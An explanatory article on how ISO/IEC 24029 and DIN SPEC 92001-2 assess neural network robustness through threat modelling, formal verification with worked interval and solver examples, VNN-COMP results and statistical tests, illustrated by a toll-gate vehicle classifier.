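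Human ratings are expensive, so developers often replace them with a formula. BLEU, a 2002 measure also in the bibliography, counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with human reference translations. Its scores are reproducible but useful only as far as they agree with human judgement. The bibliography therefore includes Graham and Baldwin (2014) on how to test whether one automatic measure tracks human judgement significantly better than another.

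Benchmarking compares several systems on a common task under common rules. ISO/IEC's examples include PROBEN1 (a 1994 collection of problems and rules for comparing training algorithms), a US government comparison of programs that classify gender from faces, and a website that hosts competitions in medical image analysis. Benchmarking's place among the empirical methods is a little odd because a score on a fixed data set is a statistic that anyone can reproduce, but the organisers do use judgement when they choose the data, the rules and the way of ranking.

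These choices can determine which algorithm ranks first. Maier-Hein and colleagues (2018), also listed in the bibliography, examined competitions in biomedical image analysis and found that an algorithm's rank often depended on the test data, the ranking scheme and the people who had labelled the images. A benchmark could help the toll operator choose between three suppliers, but the best of the three might still perform too poorly at a foggy gate.

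### DIN SPEC 92001-2: risks before tests

ISO/IEC's workflow begins with the goals and relies on the assessor already knowing which changes to worry about. Much of DIN SPEC 92001-2 is about identifying those changes.

The document separates adversarial robustness from corruption robustness. According to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, corruption robustness covers natural noise and outliers in the data. DIN also counts distribution shift and sample selection bias as corruption. Sample selection bias arises when data collection favours some cases over others. A supplier who claims corruption robustness under this document is therefore claiming more than robustness to fog and blur.

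Both halves set out the same steps. The organisation first sets the scope, context and criteria, then assesses the risk. DIN's *Robust AI*, a leaflet about the document, divides this assessment into a threat model analysis, an impact analysis and a robustness evaluation. Finally, the organisation mitigates the risk, for example by defending against attacks or strengthening the network.

At the toll gate, the threat in the adversarial half of the guidance might be a haulier who wants to pay the car toll for a lorry. The threat model sets out who the attacker is, what they know and what they can change. Here, hauliers cannot see the network's weights, but they can stick any pattern on their own lorries and check each bill to see whether it worked. To assess the impact, the operator estimates how many hauliers would try and how much revenue it would lose. In the robustness evaluation, the assessor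 searches for patterns that make the network classify a lorry as a car. If the search succeeds, the operator could retrain the network or install a sensor that counts axles.

The corruption half covers problems that arise without an attacker, such as low sun, a dirty lens or a cheaper replacement camera. The operator asks how often each will occur and which drivers would get wrong bills. Keeping the halves separate helps prevent the common mistake of treating a good score on random noise as evidence that a network can resist attacks. An attacker searches for a pattern that makes the network fail, and random noise is very unlikely to produce that pattern.

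DIN gives about five pages of the adversarial half to likelihood and impact, and only two to the robustness evaluation. That balance seems sensible for a general document, because attacks go out of date much faster than the question of who would gain from one. However, a company needs other sources for the details of a test. DIN expects the evaluation to take place in digital, simulated or physical environments, depending on where the organisation develops and uses the system. For the haulier's sticker, a digital test would be a cheap start, but a pattern that works on a screen may fail in print or on a moving lorry in the rain.

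DIN sorts the 53 requirements into priority categories and suggests that developers and operators also sort their AI modules into risk categories. Part 1 of the same series, DIN SPEC 92001-1, has a similar scheme. According to DIN, an organisation may have to justify any deviation from a requirement when, for example, human life is at risk. The recommendations are less strict for low-risk modules, which have no relevance to safety, security, privacy or ethics. DIN gives automatic text and image classification as examples of low-risk modules. These are poor examples because the risk depends on how a classifier is used, and the same kind of network that sorts holiday pictures can also sort X-rays.

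If the toll operator tests for fog but never considers hauliers with stickers, it has still followed the workflow in ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, which leaves the choice of goals to the assessor. Under DIN SPEC 92001-2, the same operator has left out the threat model analysis for adversarial robustness, and a customer or auditor can point to the requirements it has missed. But the specification leaves each organisation to develop the criteria for its own risks, so two companies could work through all 53 requirements and accept very different error rates in fog.

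An organisation can only analyse the threats that occur to it, and some failures will appear only when the system is in service. Stephan Hinze, who initiated the document and ran the company neurocat, therefore promises too much when he says in the leaflet that the document can make software more resistant to "all conceivable disruptive processes". DIN has since published *Goals, Methods and Metrics for Automated/Semi-Automated Runtime Monitoring of AI Systems* (2025), a free 69-page document on detecting failures in service. It deals with losses of performance that no attacker has caused.

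## How do the standards use mathematical proof?

The toll operator's fog test covered 2,000 pictures, but the network could still fail on a foggy picture slightly different from all of them. The formal methods in Part 2 of the ISO/IEC series are meant to address this limitation. In the introduction to Part 2, ISO/IEC says that statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance, but that proving it requires some form of formal analysis.

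The classical approach has three steps. First, the assessor describes the system in a mathematical model that captures all its possible behaviours. This is easier for a trained network than for most software, because the network is already a formula with known weights. Second, the assessor states the requirement mathematically. In ISO/IEC's example, the network labels a photograph "car", and the label must stay the same if the value of any one pixel changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 842 billion such altered versions, but the requirement still either holds or fails. Third, a program checks the requirement and returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

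### Stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability

ISO/IEC defines four properties that an assessor can examine in this way. The questions in the last column apply them to the toll gate.

| Property | Meaning | Question at the toll gate |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | How far the output stays the same when the input changes | Does a lorry keep its label if the picture gets up to 10% darker? |
| Sensitivity | How far the output varies when the input changes | How much can the network's score for "lorry" move over that range? |
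| Relevance | The ranking of inputs by their impact on the output | Do the pixels that show the wheels matter more than those that show the sky? |
| Reachability | Whether an AI agent can get to a set of states in a given environment | If the network also controls the barrier, can the barrier come down on a vehicle? |

Stability is the closest of the four to robustness and has the most detailed rules. Anyone who wants to prove that a network still performs well on noisy inputs "shall" express a stability property. The question can be closed ("is the variation under this threshold?") or open ("what is the largest stable domain?"). The criterion for judging stability "shall" define at least the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the expected property. For chaotic systems, where a small change in the input ought to change the output, ISO/IEC advises using stability only to compare one network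 with another.

Such comparisons require that the networks perform the same task and that the criterion be applied to the same domain and objective. If one supplier proves stability under 10% darkening at its own test gate and another proves it under 5% at a different gate, the toll operator can't rank their networks.

A stable network can still be wrong, like one that labels every vehicle "car". The ISO/IEC stability criterion therefore depends on prior knowledge of the expected output, which the developer may already have or may get from a simulation. Sensitivity analysis also requires an existing understanding of how the system should perform, for comparison. If the assessor uses it to show that an output stays within bounds, the analysis "shall" cover a domain.

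Two entries in the published list of definitions seem to contain editing mistakes. A note describes a more sensitive network as "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative", which contradicts the definition above it. The 2022 draft, which ISO/IEC circulated for the enquiry vote, described sensitivity as responding to informative changes. The published text also defines model checking, a verification technique, as a "formal expression of a theory", which was the draft's definition of "model". Neither mistake affects a requirement, but both would carry over into any contract that uses these definitions verbatim.

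### Local and global properties

A local property concerns the surroundings of one input. For a classifier *f* and a picture *x*, local stability within a distance ε means:

*f(x′)* = *f(x)* for every *x′* such that |*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ ε for every colour value *i*.

An adversarial example within that distance is a counterexample to this statement, so a proof rules out every attack up to that size on that picture, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The assessor can also define the surroundings differently. In an example from ISO/IEC, a correctly classified car must still be classified as a car under every rotation of up to five degrees.

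The guarantee covers only that one picture, so the toll operator needs a separate proof for each of the 2,000 pictures in its sample. The result is a share, such as "stable for 88% of the pictures", and applying that share to next winter's traffic is again a statistical inference.

A global property holds for all possible inputs. An assessor can't get one by requiring local stability everywhere, because a classifier with more than one label has a boundary between labels, and two inputs on either side of it can be arbitrarily close together. Global properties therefore usually require that for every input *x* in a region *D*, the output *f(x)* lies in a set *S* of acceptable outputs.

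To write down such a region, people have to know what the inputs mean, and a single pixel means very little by itself. ISO/IEC's example of a suitable domain is air traffic collision avoidance, where an input might be the distance to another aircraft. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe its 45 networks, each with five inputs for the state of the aircraft and five outputs, the lowest of which determines the advice to turn or to carry on. One of the ten properties that researchers check is that if another aircraft is far away and much slower, the output for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed value, whatever the exact distance and speed.

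### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs, *x₁* between 0.9 and 1.1 and *x₂* between 0.4 and 0.6. It has two processing elements and one output:

*h₁* = ReLU(*x₁* − *x₂*)
*h₂* = ReLU(*x₁* + *x₂*)
*y* = *h₂* − *h₁*

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into zero. Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to find out what *y* can be. It carries the lowest and highest possible values through each step:

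- *x₁* − *x₂* lies between 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7.
- *x₁* + *x₂* lies between 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 and 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7.
- Both ranges are positive, so ReLU changes nothing.
- *y* lies between 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

The true range is narrower. Since ReLU changes nothing here, *y* = (*x₁* + *x₂*) − (*x₁* − *x₂*) = 2*x₂*, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Interval arithmetic gives a wider range because it treats *h₁* and *h₂* as independent. Its lower bound of 0.6 combines the smallest *h₁*, which requires *x₁* = 0.9, with the largest *h₂*, which requires *x₁* = 1.1, and no single input has both values.

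| Requirement | In truth | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *y* is above 0.5 | Holds | Proof, because the lower bound is 0.6 |
| *y* is above 0.7 | Holds | No answer, because 0.7 lies inside the computed range |
| *y* is above 0.9 | Fails | Counterexample: *x₁* = 1 and *x₂* = 0.4 give *y* = 0.8 |

Interval arithmetic alone does not find the counterexample in the last row, since 0.9 also lies inside the computed range. Finding it requires trying actual inputs. Many verification programs therefore attack the network first and attempt a proof only if the attack fails.

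The network in the middle row does meet the requirement, but the method is too weak to prove it. One remedy is to split the inputs into smaller ranges and repeat the calculation for each. Halving the range of *x₁* raises the lower bound to exactly 0.7, which is just short of a proof. Halving it again raises the bound to 0.75 in all four pieces, which completes the proof. Splitting *x₂* would not have helped. Programs that use this procedure, called branch and bound, depend heavily on choosing the right place to split.

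### Solvers, abstract interpretation, reachability analysis and model checking

The assessor gives a solver a list of constraints that includes the opposite of the requirement. For the requirement "*y* is above 0.7", the list contains the input ranges, the three equations and the condition *y* ≤ 0.7. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, they are a counterexample. If it proves that no such values exist, the requirement holds.

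ReLU makes this hard because each element either passes its value on or outputs zero, and the solver may have to consider both cases. A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combines a search through these choices with ordinary arithmetic. It picks a combination and checks whether any numbers fit. If none do, it records the reason so that it can skip similar combinations. With *n* undecided elements, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations. An ACAS Xu network has 300 elements, and 2³⁰⁰ has 91 digits, so the running time depends heavily on how many combinations the solver can skip.

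Mixed-integer programming writes the same choice as a variable *a* that can only be 0 or 1. If an element receives a value *z* between a negative bound *l* and a positive bound *u*, its output *h* has to satisfy:

*h* ≥ 0, *h* ≥ *z*, *h* ≤ *u·a*, *h* ≤ *z* − *l*(1 − *a*)

These conditions force *h* = *z* when *a* = 1 and *h* = 0 when *a* = 0. An optimisation program can then search for the lowest possible *y*. In the small network it would find 0.8, which is enough to determine whether each of the three requirements holds.

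Abstract interpretation replaces the exact set of possible values with a simpler shape that is certain to contain it. Intervals and zonotopes are two such shapes, and zonotopes preserve some of the links between values. If *x₁* is written as 1 + 0.1*e₁* and *x₂* as 0.5 + 0.1*e₂*, where *e₁* and *e₂* can each be anything from −1 to 1, then *h₁* = 0.5 + 0.1*e₁* − 0.1*e₂* and *h₂* = 1.5 + 0.1*e₁* + 0.1*e₂*. Subtracting *h₁* from *h₂* cancels *e₁* and leaves *y* = 1 + 0.2*e₂*, which gives the true range of *y*.

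Real networks are harder to analyze because many elements receive a range that includes zero. ReLU bends at zero, which a zonotope can't reproduce, so the method adds some slack. The slack from each layer feeds into the next, and after many layers the computed range can be too wide to prove anything.

Reachability analysis computes the set of all outputs a network can produce, or a larger set that contains it, and checks whether that set overlaps with an unsafe set. It is most useful when a network controls something. Given the possible positions of a car, the program computes the possible steering commands, then the possible positions a moment later, and so on. ISO/IEC treats deterministic environments, where the same command in the same state always has the same effect, separately from non-deterministic ones. If a gust of wind might move the car, for example, the program has to carry every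 possible outcome into the next step, so the set of possible positions grows faster.

Model checking explores the states a system can be in and the transitions between them. At the toll gate, each state might combine the position of the vehicle, the network's label and the position of the barrier. The program follows every path and either confirms that the barrier never closes on a vehicle or gives engineers a sequence of events in which it does. Engineers first have to reduce the camera image and the network to a manageable number of states, and the proof covers only that reduced description.

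An inconclusive result can have two causes. A fast method may use shapes that are too coarse, as interval arithmetic did for "*y* is above 0.7". An exact method would eventually reach an answer but may run out of time or memory first. In a report on 2,000 pictures, the assessor should therefore count the inconclusive results separately. Counting them as failures could make the network look worse than it is, and leaving them out could make it look better than it is.

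### From design to operation

ISO/IEC applies formal methods at four stages of the life cycle. The first is design and development, where they are used to examine which features a network recognises and how separable its classes are. Suppose most of the lorries in the training pictures were driving through the same gate, which has a yellow kerb. A relevance analysis might show that the kerb influences the label more than the number of wheels does, and the developers could fix this before anyone plans a formal test.

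The second stage, verification and validation, involves covering parts of the input domain and measuring the impact of perturbations. Few programs can check a whole domain at once, so the toll operator might divide brightness into ten bands and record whether each band yields a proof, a counterexample or no answer. To measure impact, the assessor can look for the largest change that does not alter the label. In the contents list of Part 1, ISO/IEC calls this the "maximum stable space" and lists solvers, optimisation and abstract interpretation as ways to prove it. The result is often a range rather than an exact limit. If there is a proof at 5% darkening and a counterexample at 10%, the limit lies between the two.

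Deployment can invalidate a proof because the network often moves to different hardware. The ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 mentions two changes, a different arithmetic for each operation and a different order of calculation, and refers to the deployment clause of Part 2 for details. The order matters because computers round at every step. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives either 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which two numbers the computer adds first.

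Coarser arithmetic can change the output enough to break a proven requirement. Suppose the small network moves to a cheap chip that stores weights only in steps of 0.3. Its weights of 1 and −1 become 0.9 and −0.9, and the output becomes 1.62*x₂* instead of 2*x₂*. The lowest value of *y* drops from 0.8 to 0.648, so "*y* is above 0.7" is now false, even though the proof was correct for the original weights. Real chips round much more finely, but the errors can add up across the millions of weights in a real network. The assessor can either verify the network again as it will run on the chip, or prove the requirement with a margin larger than any change rounding could cause.

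Many verification programs have the same difficulty because they assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs with rounding. For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues therefore checked every counterexample on one fixed software version. If an input violated the requirement only within a tolerance of 0.0001, they gave it full points but did not treat it as refuting another program's proof.

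The last stage, operation and monitoring, covers robustness on the domain of operation and changes in robustness. If the toll operator replaces its cameras, the new pictures may lie outside the set that the proof covered, and if it retrains the network, the old proof does not cover the new network. The University of York's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* suggests using verified regions as run-time "guards". The gate could accept a label automatically when the picture falls within a verified region and send other pictures to a member of staff. For photographs, though, such regions are so small compared with the domain that staff might have to check nearly every picture.

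### How large a network can be verified?

ISO/IEC acknowledges that formal methods can have trouble with scale but says they can be applied to all types of neural networks. Verification of the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster. Guy Katz and colleagues published proofs about them in 2017, using an SMT solver they had extended to handle ReLU. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished, even though each network has only about 13,000 parameters. In 2026, three programs answered all 186 questions about ACAS Xu with a limit of 116 seconds per question, finding 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

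These results come from VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run every program on rented computers of equal cost. Its regular track grew from eight teams and 16 benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to eleven teams and 24 benchmarks in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 93.8%. It uses a graphics processor to compute linear bounds and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose. Vibecheck came second with 92.1%. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

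The winner's results on individual benchmarks vary a great deal:

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters per network | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Collision advice | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 186 of 186 (100%) |
| safeNLP | Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 1,080 of 1,080 (100%) |
| VGG16 | Photographs from ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 18 of 18 (100%) |
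| TinyImageNet | Photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 177 of 200 (88.5%) |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Traffic signs | Road signs in 43 classes | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 36 of 45 (80%) |
| ViT | Photographs in 10 classes | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 123 of 200 (61.5%) |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network here, but there were only 18 questions about it, and some of them allowed just a single pixel to change. The vision transformers in the ViT benchmark are about 2,000 times smaller and much harder to verify, partly because transformers combine their inputs in more complicated ways than ReLU networks do. The shares for CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT would be higher for a random selection of pictures, because the proposers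 removed those that a simple method could already verify.

Many of the networks are also unusual because their developers trained them to be easy to verify, which makes them less accurate. One network in the competition correctly classifies 83.5% of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection, while ordinary classifiers get well over 95%. It is provably correct and stable on 66% of the pictures for changes of up to 2/255 of the intensity range. For changes of up to 8/255, the developers trained another network of the same design, which classifies only 57.2% of the pictures correctly and is provably correct and stable on 35.5%. A toll operator would be unlikely to accept either network's accuracy, even with a proof of stability. When the proposers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 such verification questions for up to 1,000 seconds each, it left about 5% unanswered.

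The changes are mostly tiny. In the MetaRoom benchmark, a camera in a room moves or turns slightly, and the best programs solved 99 of 100 questions. But Ladner and colleagues give typical movements of a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025 degrees. ISO/IEC's own example uses a five-degree rotation, which is 20,000 times larger. One reason the benchmark's movements are so small is the same loss of information that spoiled the interval calculation for the small network. The benchmark gives each pixel its own range, so it includes countless pictures that no camera movement could produce.

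A more promising approach for fog or shadows is to put a second network in front of the classifier. This network turns a picture and a few numbers into an altered picture, and the program then verifies the two networks together over a range of those numbers. One benchmark does this for handwritten digits that lean to one side, and six programs solved all 72 questions. The proof covers only alterations that the second network can generate, so somebody still has to check that they resemble real ones.

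Counterexamples should be interpreted with the same caution. In safeNLP, a language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the programs verify only the tiny classifier that takes those numbers as input. Each of the 662 counterexamples is a set of 30 numbers, and some may not correspond to any sentence a person could type.

Verification programs can also be wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94 of these penalties, and the winner received one. The count includes claimed counterexamples that were invalid or missing. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 ViT questions, 77 more than the overall winner. This benchmark is unlikely to expose a false proof, because its proposers had removed most of the pictures with known adversarial examples. ACT also received ten penalties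 on other benchmarks. Until someone confirms its result, the winner's 61.5% is the safer figure.

An assessor can reduce the risk by running a second program that works differently, and should record the version and settings of both. In the long term, the organisers want to require each positive answer to come with a written proof that a separate, much simpler program could check.

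## How do the standards use statistical tests?

A statistical test estimates a network's performance from a sample of data, so its result can be wrong. It works for networks of any size and for changes that nobody can write as a formula, such as real fog. A proof covers every input in a set, but the sets that programs can handle are often tiny, such as camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre.

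Part 3 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series, which is still a draft dated December 2025, covers statistical tests. In the introduction, ISO/IEC presents statistical methods as a complement to proofs, because these methods can explore changing conditions more widely.

### Inside and outside the domain of use

In-domain robustness is about unusual conditions that still fall within a network's domain of use. ISO/IEC gives the example of a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Distant background voices, a cheap microphone and technical terms borrowed from English all belong to that domain, although they are less typical than clear everyday speech.

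Out-of-domain (OOD) robustness concerns inputs from outside the domain, such as Austrian German. A supplier who tests it can show Austrian customers what to expect if they use the product, without promising that it suits them.

A change in proportions also counts as out-of-domain. Suppose the developers expect equal numbers of male and female speakers, and the recogniser gets 90% of words right for men and 96% for women. Its overall accuracy is then 93%. If 80% of the actual speakers are men, accuracy drops to 91.2%, even though no single recording is unusual.

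Fog at a toll gate is in-domain only if the operator's description of the domain includes it, so a supplier could narrow the description to exclude conditions where the network performs poorly. ISO/IEC requires the organisation to document the domain and state which kind of robustness it is testing, so a buyer can at least see which conditions the domain covers.

The draft is not entirely consistent in how it separates in-domain from out-of-domain data. The clause on in-domain robustness discusses distribution shift, even though the draft defines this as data from a different distribution. The rule for performance drops compares in-domain with out-of-domain data, but one of its examples is random noise that could easily occur within the domain. Comments from national bodies may well make the text clearer.

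A system can also be robust by handing control to a person when it meets something unfamiliar. ISO/IEC allows the assessor to test how well the system detects unfamiliar inputs instead of testing the network's answers. If the toll gate sends 98 of every 100 snow-covered vehicles to a member of staff, the operator may not care that the network would have mislabelled half of them.

### Two routes to a list of perturbations

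The top-down approach starts with the domain and breaks it into parts. For a self-driving car, ISO/IEC suggests weather, lighting and road conditions, each of which leads to more specific perturbations. The bottom-up approach uses failures in real data to find kinds of perturbation that nobody had thought of.

ISO/IEC recommends the top-down route at inception, when there are no failures to study yet. At the toll gate, the operator would list conditions such as fog, snow and low sun. Later, complaints about wrong bills might show that the network labels cars with roof boxes as vans, and the operator would add roof boxes to the list. The operator can't rely on complaints alone, because people only complain after they have been charged the wrong toll.

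The draft also assigns each of its measures to one of the routes. Three of them (separability metrics, reliability engineering and curvature analysis) come under the bottom-up route, which is odd because none starts from failures in the field. In reliability engineering, for example, the assessor has to choose a noise distribution before testing.

### Duties from inception to retirement

The draft attaches duties to every stage of a system's life, and many of them are requirements.

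| Stage | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Specify robustness objectives and metrics; set and justify thresholds, at the latest during design | Describe the type, variability and intensity of the expected challenges |
| Design and development | Describe the data and define an assessment scheme; set thresholds for any new risks | |
| Verification and validation | Cover as much of the domain as possible; compare each part with its threshold; test perturbations separately where possible, and in meaningful combinations | Keep the content of test data independent of the training data |
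| Deployment | Consider changed arithmetic and reordered calculations in any assessment of new hardware | Check that new hardware or software does not break the thresholds |
| Operation | Regularly collect representative data and apply the same thresholds | |
| Operation with continued learning | Test on both the old and the new data distribution, and keep the results | |
| Re-evaluation | Repeat the original tests; document how the network and the domain have changed | Use data that represent the domain as it is now |
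| Retirement | | Make a final assessment, which can help the designers of the next system |

Of these duties, testing combinations could take the most work. If the toll operator tests fog, darkness and a dirty lens at three strengths each, it needs nine tests to cover them one at a time and another 54 to cover every combination of two or three. ISO/IEC requires only "meaningful combinations" and lets the organisation decide which those are. Fog with darkness is an obvious choice, since both are common on winter mornings.

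The organisation also decides how often to repeat the tests in operation. It must base the frequency on its risk assessment and test high-risk applications more often, but the draft specifies no minimum frequency.

### Three types of data set

The choice of data matters more here than in a proof. A proof needs a formal definition of the perturbation, whereas a statistical test may define "fog" only through the foggy pictures in the data set. ISO/IEC distinguishes three types of data set:

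- A *common data set* is a single collection that resembles the data expected in use. The assessor usually runs a program that alters each item, for example by adding synthetic fog.
- *Instance-level contrastive data* consist of pairs, each with a normal and an abnormal version of the same item. Ideally, the two versions differ only in the condition under test. A pair might show the same lorry at the same gate just before and just after fog rolled in.
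- *Set-level contrastive data* consist of two separate collections, one normal and one abnormal, which may differ in size and source. An example is 1,000 pictures from clear days and 1,000 others from foggy days.

Separate sets of pictures for each condition are easy to collect, but a difference in accuracy between them is hard to interpret. If the clear pictures are from August and the foggy ones from November, the clear set will contain more caravans, which may account for some of the difference. ISO/IEC requires the condition under test to be the main difference between the two sets, so the operator would have to match the traffic in them as closely as it can.

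The organisation can select existing data, generate new data, search an archive for matching pairs or transform data it already has. It must document and justify the method, including its selection criteria and any software.

The same clause describes cross-validation and bootstrap resampling, in which developers retrain a network many times on different parts of the data and measure how much the scores vary. This helps them choose a training method, but they learn little about how the finished network performs in fog, because each round produces a different network and the pictures need not show fog.

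### Five families of measures

| Family | What the assessor computes | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | The difference between scores in expected and unexpected conditions | Pass or fail |
| Targeted response tests | The share of test cases in which the network responds wrongly to a known change | Pass or fail |
| Separability metrics | An estimated lower bound on the smallest change that alters the decision | Comparison of models |
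| Statistical reliability engineering | The probability that a random perturbation violates a property | Pass or fail |
| Curvature analysis | How strongly the surface formed by the network's outputs curves | Comparison of models |

For the three families that support a pass, the organisation has to set the threshold before the assessment. It bases the threshold on the task, domain, use case, and existing knowledge and good practice. ISO/IEC suggests no values.

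### Performance drops and their margin of error

To measure a performance drop, the assessor applies the same metric in normal and abnormal conditions and subtracts one score from the other. The metric must suit the task, and ISO/IEC refers to other standards for appropriate metrics. This is the simplest of the five families, and ISO/IEC considers it especially useful for out-of-domain robustness.

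Suppose another motorway operator allows accuracy to drop by up to five percentage points in fog. Its network gets 95% of 1,000 clear pictures right and 91% of 1,000 separate foggy ones. The measured drop is four points, so the network passes.

A different 2,000 pictures would have given a slightly different result. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the two accuracies and *n₁* and *n₂* the numbers of pictures, the 95% interval for the drop is approximately:

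(*p₁* − *p₂*) ± 1.96 × √( *p₁*(1 − *p₁*)/*n₁* + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)/*n₂* )

The interval here is 0.04 ± 0.022, or a drop of about 1.8 to 6.2 percentage points. If the operator repeated the test many times with new pictures and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true drop. Because this interval extends above five points, the data are compatible with a network that breaks the five-point limit.

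The draft's threshold clause does not mention this uncertainty. Under it, the system "shall be considered robust" if the measured drop is lower than the threshold. The corresponding clauses for targeted tests and reliability engineering also compare only the measured value with the limit.

This omission gives a supplier who is worried about the result a reason to test on fewer pictures, because a network that should fail is more likely to pass a small test by luck. For example, a network whose true accuracy is 95% in clear air and 89% in fog should fail, because its true drop is six points. With 10,000 pictures in each set, it has less than a 1% chance of passing. The chance rises to about one in five with 1,000 pictures and about one in three with 100.

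A stricter rule would pass a network only if the whole interval lies below the limit. The operator could write this rule into its contract without waiting for a better standard. It would then need about 5,000 pictures in each set for a network with a measured drop of four points to pass.

Paired data can reduce that number. Suppose the foggy pictures are altered versions of the same 1,000 clear pictures, and the fog turns 50 correct answers into wrong ones and 10 wrong answers into correct ones. The drop is still four points, but the interval now runs from about 2.5 to 5.5 points, because only the 60 pictures whose result changed contribute to the uncertainty. The network would still not pass under the stricter rule, but it would come much closer with the same number of clear pictures.

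### Targeted tests and zero failures

If the assessor can model a change explicitly, a targeted test can check how the network responds to it. ISO/IEC cites CheckList (Ribeiro et al., 2020), a method for testing language software. One of its tests swaps neighbouring characters to imitate typing errors, and another adds a random web address to the end of a social media post. Neither change should alter the output. A third test adds a positive phrase to a text, which should not make a sentiment classifier much less confident that the text is positive.

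These tests are inexpensive because they often don't require correct answers. The assessor only compares the outputs before and after the change. Like a proof of stability, though, they don't show that a consistent output is correct.

The assessor measures the share of test cases that fail and compares it with the threshold. Suppose a bank adds typing errors to 3,000 randomly chosen complaints, and the category the network assigns never changes. The measured failure rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 3,000, that chance is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The bank can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

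When no test fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. In 3,000 tests, a single failure would raise that limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

The draft does not distinguish between zero failures in 3,000 tests and zero failures in ten. Both give a measured rate of zero, which is below any threshold, but ten tests without a failure only support a failure rate below about 26%. The tests also have to be independent. If the bank tries 300 different typing errors on each of ten complaints, it runs 3,000 tests but learns little about other complaints.

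### Estimating rare failures

For some products, a failure rate of 0.1% is far too high. To support a rate below one in a million, an assessor would need about three million tests without a failure. Estimating the rate takes even more tests. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) states that estimating a failure probability near 10⁻ʳ with an error of 10% requires about 10ʳ⁺² random samples. For a rate of one in a million, that is 100 million samples, of which about 100 would be failures.

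Engineers who study bridges and power plants have long had this problem, and they developed statistical reliability engineering to address it. ISO/IEC cites two papers that apply methods from this field to neural networks.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) proposes measuring robustness as the probability that a random input violates a property. The assessor chooses a distribution of inputs, such as uniform noise around one picture, and a function *s* that measures how close the network is to a mistake. For a classifier, *s* is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one, and a value of zero or more counts as a violation.

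Their method, adaptive multi-level splitting, approaches the violations in stages. Applied to a picture of a lorry at the toll gate, it would go as follows:

1. The program creates 10,000 noisy versions of the picture and calculates *s* for each. Perhaps all of them are still correct.
2. It keeps the tenth with the highest *s*, which are the nearest misses, and copies them until there are 10,000 again.
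3. It moves each copy by many small random steps and rejects any step that takes *s* back below the level just reached.
4. It repeats the selection until the level reaches zero, and then multiplies the shares from all the rounds.

If the program keeps one tenth of the samples in each of six rounds and 30% of the last group are violations, the estimated probability of a violation is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or three in ten million.

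Webb and colleagues tested this on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. A formal method had already determined whether each of 500 properties of the network held, and 172 had counterexamples. Splitting found a counterexample for each of the 172, and a typical run took about three seconds. Plain sampling took about three minutes per run and missed eight of the rarest, even with ten billion samples. Splitting also worked on an image classifier with about two million parameters, where its estimates agreed with those from plain sampling.

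If a property has no violations, the procedure would never end. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it when the estimated probability of a violation falls below a tiny preset threshold and report zero, but this does not prove that there are no violations. They also warn that the method can miss counterexamples that matter when there is a real attacker, who needs only one, however rare.

In another experiment, they trained a network for handwritten digits to resist changes of up to 0.1 of the intensity range. During training, its robustness to changes of up to 0.2 improved, but its robustness to changes of up to 0.3 began to decline after about 20 rounds. Passing a test at one noise level is therefore weak evidence that a network would pass at a higher one.

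### A test with a stated risk of error

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turns this estimate into a pass/fail test. The user sets a critical probability, which is the highest violation rate they will accept, and a significance level, which limits the risk of passing a network that exceeds that rate.

The program can work with as few as two noisy versions of a picture. In each round, it replaces the version further from a mistake with a new random one that is closer to a mistake than the version it replaces. With two versions, each round roughly halves the share of the noise that remains under consideration. The network fails as soon as all the versions are violations. It passes if at least one version is still not a violation after a set number of rounds.

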